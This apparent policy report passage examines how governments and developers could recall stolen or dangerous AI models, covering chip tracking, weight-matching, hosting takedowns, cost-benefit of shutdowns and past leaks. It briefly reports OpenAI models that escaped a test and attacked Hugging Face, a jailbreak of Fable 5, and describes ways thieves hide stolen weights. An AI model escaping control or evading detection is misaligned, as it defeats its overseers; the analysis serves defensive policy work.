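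The rule narrows but doesn't entirely reverse BIS's old position that remote access is not an export, according to another law firm's alert, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It gives cloud companies abroad a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but no similar reason to find out which models those customers are running. It also doesn't cover a Canadian with a stolen model.

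BIS used the same rule to abolish its export category for model weights. It had created the category for certain advanced closed models in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the framework. US export law now has detailed rules on chips but no separate entry for model weights.

Even without new legislation, an American cloud company can usually cut off a customer who is running a stolen model, because cloud contracts generally let the company suspend customers who break the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the owner of a stolen trade secret ask a federal court, in extraordinary circumstances and without warning the thief, to order the seizure of property to stop the secret from spreading. The weights of a closed model would probably qualify as a trade secret. Finding out which customer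 has the weights is harder than taking action against that customer.

### Recognising a stolen model

The quickest method is to compare hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from files. Identical files always produce the same hash. A developer could give every cloud company the hash of its model's weights without revealing the weights. But if a thief changes a single number in the file, the hash will be completely different.

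Comparing the weights directly is more reliable. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so an altered model is still much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. A careful thief can hide the resemblance by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the file without changing the model's answers. Investigators may be able to reverse this by matching the units up again, but they need both files in readable form. No developer will want to send its weights to every cloud company, so the suspicious file would have to go to the developer or to a third party both companies trust.

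Investigators who can't see a model's file may still be able to identify the model from its answers. A developer can train its model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to any suspicious service. This could expose a copy behind a public website, but not one that a thief keeps private. A thief might also filter out the answer or train the habit away. False alarms are also possible, because a model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of that model's quirks without containing any of its weights. Cutting off a customer on this evidence alone would therefore be risky.

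Cloud companies also promise not to look inside their customers' machines, and doing so is becoming harder. Nvidia's recent chips have a confidential-computing mode that makes it difficult even for the chip's owner to read what a customer is running. This mode can protect a hospital's patient records, but a thief can also use it to hide a stolen model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest getting around this by requiring customers to register or license any model they run at large scale. Customers would then have to show where their model came from, so the cloud company would no longer have to recognise the stolen one. They expect this to be hard to verify and enforce. A thief could register the stolen model as a harmless open one of the same size, and the cloud company would have to inspect the file to find out.

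### How little hardware a stolen copy needs

Suppose a thief takes a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the file is one terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, too little to hold the model. Eight H200s, Nvidia's next chip, have about 1.1 terabytes, just enough for the weights and a little working space. Eight of the newer B300s have more than two terabytes. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

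SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as linked machines that can do at least 10^20 operations a second. An H100 or H200 can do about 10^15, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them, or 12,500 servers like the thief's. The thief could rent one server in a cluster that big, but training a covered model on a single server would take almost 400 years, so the operator's duties would not have applied.

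Compression further reduces the hardware a thief needs. Storing each number in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which fits on four H200s or a server full of old H100s, though the answers usually get slightly worse. Some developers already publish their models in this compact form, so a thief can't always halve the file again. Someone who can tolerate very slow answers can also keep much of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than chip memory and isn't covered by any chip rule.

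Serving other people takes more hardware, but two servers could be enough for a criminal service with 10,000 subscribers. This estimate assumes that a server produces 5,000 words a second, that each active user gets 20 words a second, and that one subscriber in 20 is active at any moment. Each server could then serve 250 people at once, and 500 would be active. The table applies the same assumptions to four thresholds from laws and proposals.

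| Threshold | H100s | Eight-chip servers | Subscribers it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored hardware under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 2 | 10,000 |
| BIS rule on remote access | About 760 | 95 | 475,000 |
| Identity check suggested by O'Brien and colleagues | 1,000 | 125 | 625,000 |
| Computing cluster in SB 1047 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 62.5 million |

The BIS figure is converted from the rule's limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. The subscriber figures could easily be several times too high or too low, because speed varies with the model and the length of the answers. Even so, a service with thousands of customers would be far below every threshold except the draft treaty's.

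Given these numbers, checks on cloud customers wouldn't stop small-scale private use of a stolen model, but they could limit how widely someone uses it. An attacker who wants to run 100,000 AI agents at once, for instance to break into as many companies as possible, would need about 400 servers, or 3,200 chips, at the assumed speed. Most criminals couldn't buy nearly that many quietly, and a cloud company would notice a new customer who asked for them. The attacker could split the order among 20 companies, but would then need 20 sets of false documents and payment details. Anyone selling access to many subscribers would also have to advertise, so the police could sign up and test the model.

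### Sites that distribute weights

A hosting site cannot affect copies people have already downloaded, so it has to act quickly. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second, and most of a day at a tenth of that speed. A site that removes a leaked model within an hour might stop nearly all home users from completing the download. On a data centre server with a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the download takes less than 15 minutes.

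Hosting sites can recognise a copy more easily than cloud companies can, because public uploads are normally readable. A site could compare hashes to block exact copies at upload, and compare weights to find altered ones. Someone can defeat both checks by encrypting the file before uploading it, but they then have to give the password to everyone who wants the model, which makes it harder to find and use.

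The law gives hosts more reason to remove stolen weights than dangerous ones. In the United States, a host that promptly removes infringing material after a complaint from the copyright owner is largely protected from liability. Developers can use this procedure, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since software rather than a human author sets the numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about such content and don't act quickly. A stolen trade secret would probably count as illegal, but a model that its developer published lawfully and that later turned out to be dangerous would not, unless some other law banned it.

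SB 1047 placed no duties on hosting sites. A legislature could require them to remove a model when a regulator finds it dangerous. In the United States, such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge, because some courts have treated publishing software code as speech. Without such a law, a site that removes a lawfully published model is mostly applying its own rules or voluntarily agreeing to the developer's request.

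A takedown also has no effect on copies that people share over BitTorrent, or on sites in countries that ignore takedown requests.

### Chips that report where they are

A government can also try to regulate the chips. Barnett, who thinks recall is impossible once weights escape, still wants governments to know where AI chips are. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent from large data centres, so that most of the hardware stayed with a few companies. New chips would have to verify their location repeatedly to keep working.

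One method locates a chip by timing its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it has. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

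Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The bill's requirements have varied between drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted inspections of the buyer's site or certificates from an American company as alternatives to electronic checks. A June amendment by Huizenga (2026) starts with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect that someone had diverted or illegally accessed a chip.

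Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

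In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

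Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, must use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to comply with export controls. The software combines server data with measurements of signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

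The location estimates are also rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

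For a stolen model, the bigger weakness is that a location check doesn't show what the chip is running, so a thief who rents a server in Ohio would pass every time. The check helps indirectly, by making it harder to stockpile chips that no government knows about. Such stockpiles exist. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A location system that caught 99% of smuggled chips would greatly reduce the number available for training a new model. But if smugglers tried to move 10,000 chips, 100 would still get through, enough for 12 servers that could each run a stolen model.

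### Chips that need a licence and weights that need a key

A chip that needed a licence to run would give governments more power than one that only reported its location. In one common design, the chip counts the operations it performs. The manufacturer or a regulator sends it a digitally signed licence for a fixed amount of work, and when the chip has done that much work, it slows down or stops until it gets another licence. The licence can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't have to be online. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop once its licence ran out.

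Licensing chips would still not stop a model quickly. A chip with a month's licence could run a stolen copy for up to a month after the theft, and the issuer would have to know which chip to refuse a new licence. Chips already in use might not support the system, and they will keep working for years.

Nvidia opposes such controls, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has a security reason, since anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could issue unlimited ones, and anyone who took over the licensing system could shut down data centres around the world. It also has a commercial reason, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can switch off. Even location checks have caused suspicion. China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, according to Nellis and Martina in *Nvidia Develops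 Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*.

Congress has avoided the dispute over kill switches in chips. A campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the act doesn't require "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch". The page describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the quoted clause only means that the act doesn't require them. In either case, the chip bill closest to passing would help the government find chips but give it no new way to stop them.

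A developer can instead encrypt the weights and keep the key. When the customer starts the model, the chip sends the developer a signed report showing that it is running approved software in its protected mode, and the developer sends back a key that works only inside that chip. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending keys. Copies that are already running continue until the key expires or the machine restarts. Shorter-lived keys make withdrawal faster, but they cause an outage whenever the developer's server fails.

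Of all these measures, key-locked weights come closest to a real recall, and they would suit a licensed customer such as a bank that wants the model on its own machines. They could also make theft less useful, since a thief who copied only the encrypted file couldn't run it. But the developer has to lock the file before it leaves, and at some point during training the weights exist in readable form on the developer's own machines, where a thief could take them without needing a key. Someone who broke the chip's protections, as researchers have already done with Nvidia's, could extract the weights and share them without the lock.

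Shevlane considered software controls for models that run on users' own machines, such as disguising the code and making the model resistant to further training. He concluded that a cloud service was still the better place for controls, because the user has no copy to tamper with. The problem is more basic for open-weight developers, who want anyone to be able to run, study and change their models without asking permission. A key that the developer can withhold would prevent that.

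### What a government can ask for at home and abroad

Suppose an American developer learns in 2027 that a stolen copy of its model is running on rented servers. If the servers are in Ohio and belong to an American company, the developer can call the company that day, and a court can order a shutdown if the company hesitates. The company will probably cooperate, as Amazon did in June 2026, because it has little reason to protect a customer using stolen property.

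If the servers are in Frankfurt, the legal route depends on who owns them. An American court can order an American cloud company to act at its German data centre, although the company may object if German law forbids what the court wants. If a German company owns the servers, the FBI has to ask the German police. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members keep a contact point open around the clock and can quickly order a company to preserve data. Such an order secures the evidence but doesn't stop the model. The German authorities would have to stop it under their own law, and they probably could, since stealing trade secrets is a crime there too. Formal requests between governments often take months, so informal contact between police forces would matter a great deal.

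The United States can also put pressure on data centres in friendly countries by controlling their supply of chips. Under the November rule, data centres that fail to get the required licence may "face future export restrictions", and Nvidia can refuse to supply a neocloud that won't install its software. These threats are effective against a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but they are too slow for an emergency, and using them often would encourage allies to look for other suppliers.

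If the servers are in Shenzhen, an American court order has no force unless the owner also does business in the United States. China does not belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Its government might stop a criminal who was using the model against Chinese companies, but it might also want the model for itself, or might have ordered the theft.

The United States has tried to attach conditions to the chips it sells to China. A January export rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers of certain chips to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials can't easily inspect Chinese data centres, so their main sanction is to refuse the next shipment. That threat is weakening. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under licence, and one of the bills bound for the defence package would ban sales of its more advanced Blackwell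 chips there for at least 18 months. A ban would give Chinese companies fewer chips on which to run a stolen model, but Washington would then have fewer sales to withhold if they ran one.

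## Whether shutting down only the copies within reach does more good than harm

If a thief is running a stolen model in Shenzhen, an American order to withdraw the model cuts off all other users but leaves the thief's copy running. Some of the customers who lose access were using the model to find and fix software weaknesses before criminals could exploit them. Critics therefore argue that an order that reaches only some copies can leave people less safe than no order.

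### The objection that withdrawal disarms defenders

Two days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, security specialists published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter. Signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

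The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but not uniquely good. Stamos explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would do whatever Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, with no classifier to block it, and so would Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could quickly switch to another model.

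Stamos did think one ability deserved regulation. Mythos could work through a program as large as Firefox for hours, find a series of flaws and combine them into a complete working attack. Amazon had not claimed to get Fable 5 to do this. Stamos wanted written rules that applied only to complete attacks.

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar case in the Transformer article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, arguing that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that other models were already acquiring these abilities. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model, did so in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Krikorian accepts that these results don't prove other models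 equal Mythos, and that a control can provide "friction and time".

Krikorian also described what defenders stood to lose. Firefox's developers had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 Firefox security fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

These two complaints are in tension, because if attackers can easily replace a withdrawn model, defenders probably can too. Defenders also had Opus 4.8 on the evening of 12 June, and Anthropic reported that the earlier Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February. The objection is strongest if attackers can switch models and defenders can't. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

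### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-known example comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company wanted an AI model to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading hosted models. They had to submit real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

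Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thinks the case shows how limits on hosted models can make software less secure. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

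Nobody had withdrawn the hosted models, though. Their safeguards had blocked Hugging Face, which wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on such models. A defender whose requests are refused is still in much the same position as one whose model has gone offline, so the case shows that a defender can find a substitute quickly if it has the hardware and staff to run it. Hugging Face is unusually well equipped to do this, unlike most hospitals.

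The example is also weakened because the attackers were the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, not a criminal with a stolen copy. OpenAI had custody of the models and could have stopped the attack by switching them off. According to OpenAI (2026), it later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved, and admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. Stamos mentions a prediction by the security engineer Niels Provos that companies will keep an open-weight model as a backup because they can no longer rely on American providers. Companies that do this will lose less in the next shutdown, and they will also have models that an order to an American developer can't switch off.

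### What a partial shutdown can still achieve

Most people who would misuse a hosted model have no way to get a stolen copy. A thief also has reasons not to share. A government that steals a model for espionage benefits from being the only outsider to have it, and every additional user makes discovery more likely. A criminal who sells access is easier to trace, and someone who has only copied the file may not have a machine that can run it. If the thief keeps the copy private, shutting down the hosted model can therefore take it away from nearly everyone who was misusing it, though not from the thief.

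A shutdown also gives defenders time to install security fixes. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack people who haven't updated. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. Anthropic's public models built fewer, even with their safeguards off. Taking the best model offline while people update would make such attacks harder.

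This advantage doesn't last long. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a newer version of the model Hugging Face used, could do similar work. It turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Shutting down hosted models would not have prevented that.

How much time defenders need depends on who they are. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to protect themselves against Mythos. Smaller projects take much longer. Krikorian notes that by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, and a shutdown several times as long would probably have left most of those flaws unpatched. These projects mainly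 need more people to check reports and write fixes.

Defenders can keep using the model if the developer can still serve approved users, as Commerce allowed with Mythos 5 from 26 June. If the original order had included a list of approved users, it would have addressed much of the signatories' complaint.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that relying on restricted access would let a few companies and agencies decide who could use the most capable AI, and that a government could use that power to punish a company it disliked. It adds that other countries might turn to Chinese models for fear that Washington would cut them off. These concerns about approved lists are reasonable, since Commerce's list contained only American institutions and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

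The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from better security. As evidence of neglect, it points to a proposed $700 million cut to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. But the proposal doesn't show that restricting access led to the cut, and a government can suspend a model for three weeks and still pay for patching. The think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mainly objects to making such restrictions a long-term policy.

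### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them matters. One unit is a fixed amount of harm, such as a million dollars of damage from hacking.

The harm a shutdown averts each week is the total weekly harm from misuse of the model, times the share done through copies within reach, times the share of those misusers who find no substitute. The calculation then subtracts the harm defenders would have prevented with the model. It assumes that misusers who find a substitute cause as much harm as before, which favours the critics, and that the shutdown lasts three weeks, about as long as the one in June.

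| | No leak | Theft by one state | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly harm from all misuse of the model | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| Share through copies within reach | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those misusers who find a substitute | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Harm averted each week | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Defensive work lost each week | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net benefit each week | +20 | +20 | −18 |
| Net benefit over three weeks | +60 | +60 | −54 |

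The theft by one state adds 25 units of harm a week but doesn't change the benefit of the shutdown, because the state causes that harm whether or not the hosted model is running. Critics who point to a thief's working copy therefore also have to show that the shutdown makes the thief more dangerous, which it could if defenders needed the model to protect themselves against that state. In this example, the defensive loss would have to double, from 20 units to 40, to cancel the benefit.

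A public leak reverses the result. Many misusers switch to the leaked copy, which has no external safeguards, and nearly all the others can do the same when the hosted service closes. The shutdown then prevents almost no misuse, but law-abiding defenders lose the model because they are unlikely to use stolen weights.

The result depends most on what share of misusers can switch to a substitute. Even with no leak, the shutdown only breaks even if 80% can switch, and it does net harm of 10 units a week if 90% can. After a public leak, if only 60% of the remaining misusers could switch, perhaps because the file was too large for the rest to run, the net harm would fall from 18 units a week to 4.

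If the other numbers stay the same, the length of the shutdown changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is positive or negative. Approved access for defenders matters more. If it cut the defensive loss from 20 units to 5, a shutdown with no leak would do more good than harm unless more than 95% of misusers could switch.

Defenders can look for substitutes too. The loss of 20 units could arise if the model prevented 40 units of harm a week and half of that work moved to other models. If 90% of both attackers and defenders could switch, a shutdown with no leak would avert 10 units of harm and lose 4 units of protection. A shutdown therefore matters less when everyone has good substitutes, but it does more harm than good only when attackers can switch much more easily than defenders.

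Whether the June order did more good than harm depends on which ability the government was trying to withhold. Nearly everyone who wanted to find individual flaws could have used another model, so if that was the concern, Stamos was probably right that the order did more harm than good. But few of the models tested on ExploitGym were good at building complete attacks. Willison describes it as a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. In results published in May, Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other model tested solved fewer than 15.

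Officials may have feared that the jailbreak would eventually unlock this ability in Fable 5. Attackers who wanted the ability had few good substitutes for that model. The closest was another American company's hosted model, which the government could also have ordered offline. Withdrawing Anthropic's model would have achieved little unless the other was withdrawn too, in which case it might have achieved a great deal.

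### How soon an open model catches up

As other models improve, a larger share of misusers can switch to them. Open-weight models matter most, because a government can't later withdraw every copy.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking.

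The lag is shorter for some tasks. In August, two months after Fable 5 came out, GLM-5.3 outscored it on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed on a test of building exploits. This supports Stamos's distinction between finding flaws and building complete attacks, and suggests that a shutdown can withhold the ability to build complete attacks for longer.

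*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by taking an open model's score on a common index and counting the days since a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. However, benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought that K3.1 Pro's predecessor was at least four months behind and probably six.

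Raschka's figures also show that the June order would soon have lost its purpose if Commerce had kept it in force. By 4 November, less than five months after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 in general ability. A stolen copy of Fable 5 would have lost most of its special value by then, though it may have kept its advantage in complete attacks a little longer because the gap in hacking ability was larger.

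To include this lag in the illustrative calculation, suppose that nobody has stolen the model and that the share of misusers who can switch rises steadily from 60% to 100% over 26 weeks. The harm that the shutdown prevents then falls from 40 units a week to zero. If defenders keep losing 20 units a week, the shutdown does more harm than good in each week after the 13th. If defenders find substitutes at the same pace as misusers, its weekly net benefit shrinks to zero by week 26 but never turns negative. In both cases, most of the benefit comes in the first three months.

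Shutting down a model tends to cause more disruption the longer it has been available. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few companies depended on it. Stamos said that pulling Opus 4.8 instead would have caused serious failures around the world, because most companies have no automatic fallback and haven't tested what would happen if they switched models. A government that suspects a model is dangerous therefore has good reason to act soon after its release.

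Six months is long enough to patch a browser and persuade most people to update it, but much too short to put in place the defences that Leicht and Phillips-Robins want against biological weapons, such as new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment. AISI's figures also apply only to hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release a model. Someone who steals an unreleased model from inside a developer therefore gets a longer lead over open models, perhaps by several months. Shutting down public access would not help in that case, because the public never had access.

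A model that catches up in ability can still be too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the file is 1.5 terabytes and needs something like a server with eight B300 chips. Most users will pay a hosting company to run such a model, and a government can order the hosting companies in its own country to stop. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year, so such orders become less effective over time.

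### Distillation and the length of the lag

A shutdown could lengthen the lag if open-weight developers learn from closed models by distillation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy.

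If the agencies are right, a closed model that goes offline stops supplying answers to its competitors, and open models will take longer to match it. In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a related prediction that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

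In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) disagrees, pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 after American companies had tightened their defences. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own design innovations. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and could have used answers it had collected earlier. Still, tighter defences hadn't stopped open models from improving within a few months, so a three-week shutdown would probably have had little effect on the lag.

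Distillation also makes a private theft more dangerous. A state with stolen weights can query the model as often as its hardware allows, with no developer watching for suspicious accounts. It can then train a different model on the answers and let a company publish it. Comparing the weights wouldn't reveal the theft, because the new model would contain none of the original's. The new model might not match the original, but it could give thousands of people a substitute months before they would otherwise have had one. The illustrative calculation would then be much closer to the one for the public leak than to the one for theft by one state, even though the state had never shared the stolen file.

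## What happened when models and other software got out

No developer has publicly tried to recover a frontier model's stolen weights. The best evidence on how such an attempt would go comes from smaller models that leaked between 2022 and 2024, a breach at an AI hosting company in October 2026, and police operations against other kinds of software.

| Case | What got out | Response | Known result |
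|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | An image model and source code | Copyright notices | One notice covered 24 GitHub repositories; the model kept circulating |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Four language models | Copyright notices | One notice covered 403 GitHub repositories; the BitTorrent copies were unaffected |
| Miqu, 2024 | A compressed copy of an old Mistral model | A public acknowledgement | No known removals |
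| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Some customers' incomplete weights | New credentials, tighter security and a report to the police | No known recovery of weights |
| Cobalt Strike, 2024 | Unlicensed copies of a security tool | Police requests to internet companies | 593 of 690 reported addresses went offline |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Malware on private computers | A delete command sent under court warrants | The FBI cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks |

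### Three leaked models

The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures. Anlatan made its image model by training Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on anime-style art. On 6 October 2022, three days after the image generator launched, an intruder broke into the company's private code repositories, and the model was soon on BitTorrent. It was small enough to run on a gaming computer.

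Anlatan responded with copyright notices. In one that GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) listed a repository that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 forks (copies made by other users). Anlatan had to find and list every fork itself. It wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. Many of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original repository had "ImageAI", so the user had probably renamed the original to make it harder to find.

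The leaked model also became hard to trace, because hobbyists merged image models to make new ones. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user claimed that a popular image model infringed Anlatan's copyright and cited a complaint the company had sent to Google about leaked model files. Another user dismissed the claim as spam. The complaint to Google does not prove that a later model contains the leaked files.

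Meta lost control of LLaMA without anyone breaking in. On 24 February 2023, it offered the model to approved researchers in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package a week later. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 gigabytes.

On 20 March 2023, Meta's agent sent GitHub a notice that named one repository, llama-dl, and said that most of its forks infringed to the same extent (Meta, 2023). GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, and published the notice the next day. But llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made LLaMA harder to find without deleting any copy of the model.

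In June two US senators asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights and what it had done to track them since. In their letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they predicted that models like LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors" once they were public. A month later Meta released LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download, which left it little reason to keep tracking down copies of the original.

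In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Within days Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Mistral did not visibly try to recall the model. Instead, Mensch suggested on the model's page that the user might credit Mistral. Other users converted the files into a form easier to train further and built new models from them.

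Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer that gives each customer a differently marked copy can work out whose copy leaked, which may deter customers from leaking and help a court identify the person responsible. Watermarks don't help retrieve copies strangers have already downloaded.

Counts of takedowns can make a recall look more successful than it was. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, though not the weights of any model. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online. A count of repositories is also a poor measure of how many people still have the file. Some repositories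 may never have held it, and the count leaves out anyone who downloaded it without making a fork.

These cases mostly show what a company can achieve with copyright notices. No government tried to recall NovelAI's model, LLaMA or Miqu, and none of these models was dangerous enough to justify a large police operation. A government might have seized computers or prosecuted the uploaders, but it would still have had to find everyone who downloaded the files, and BitTorrent has no central list of downloaders.

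### The Fireworks breach

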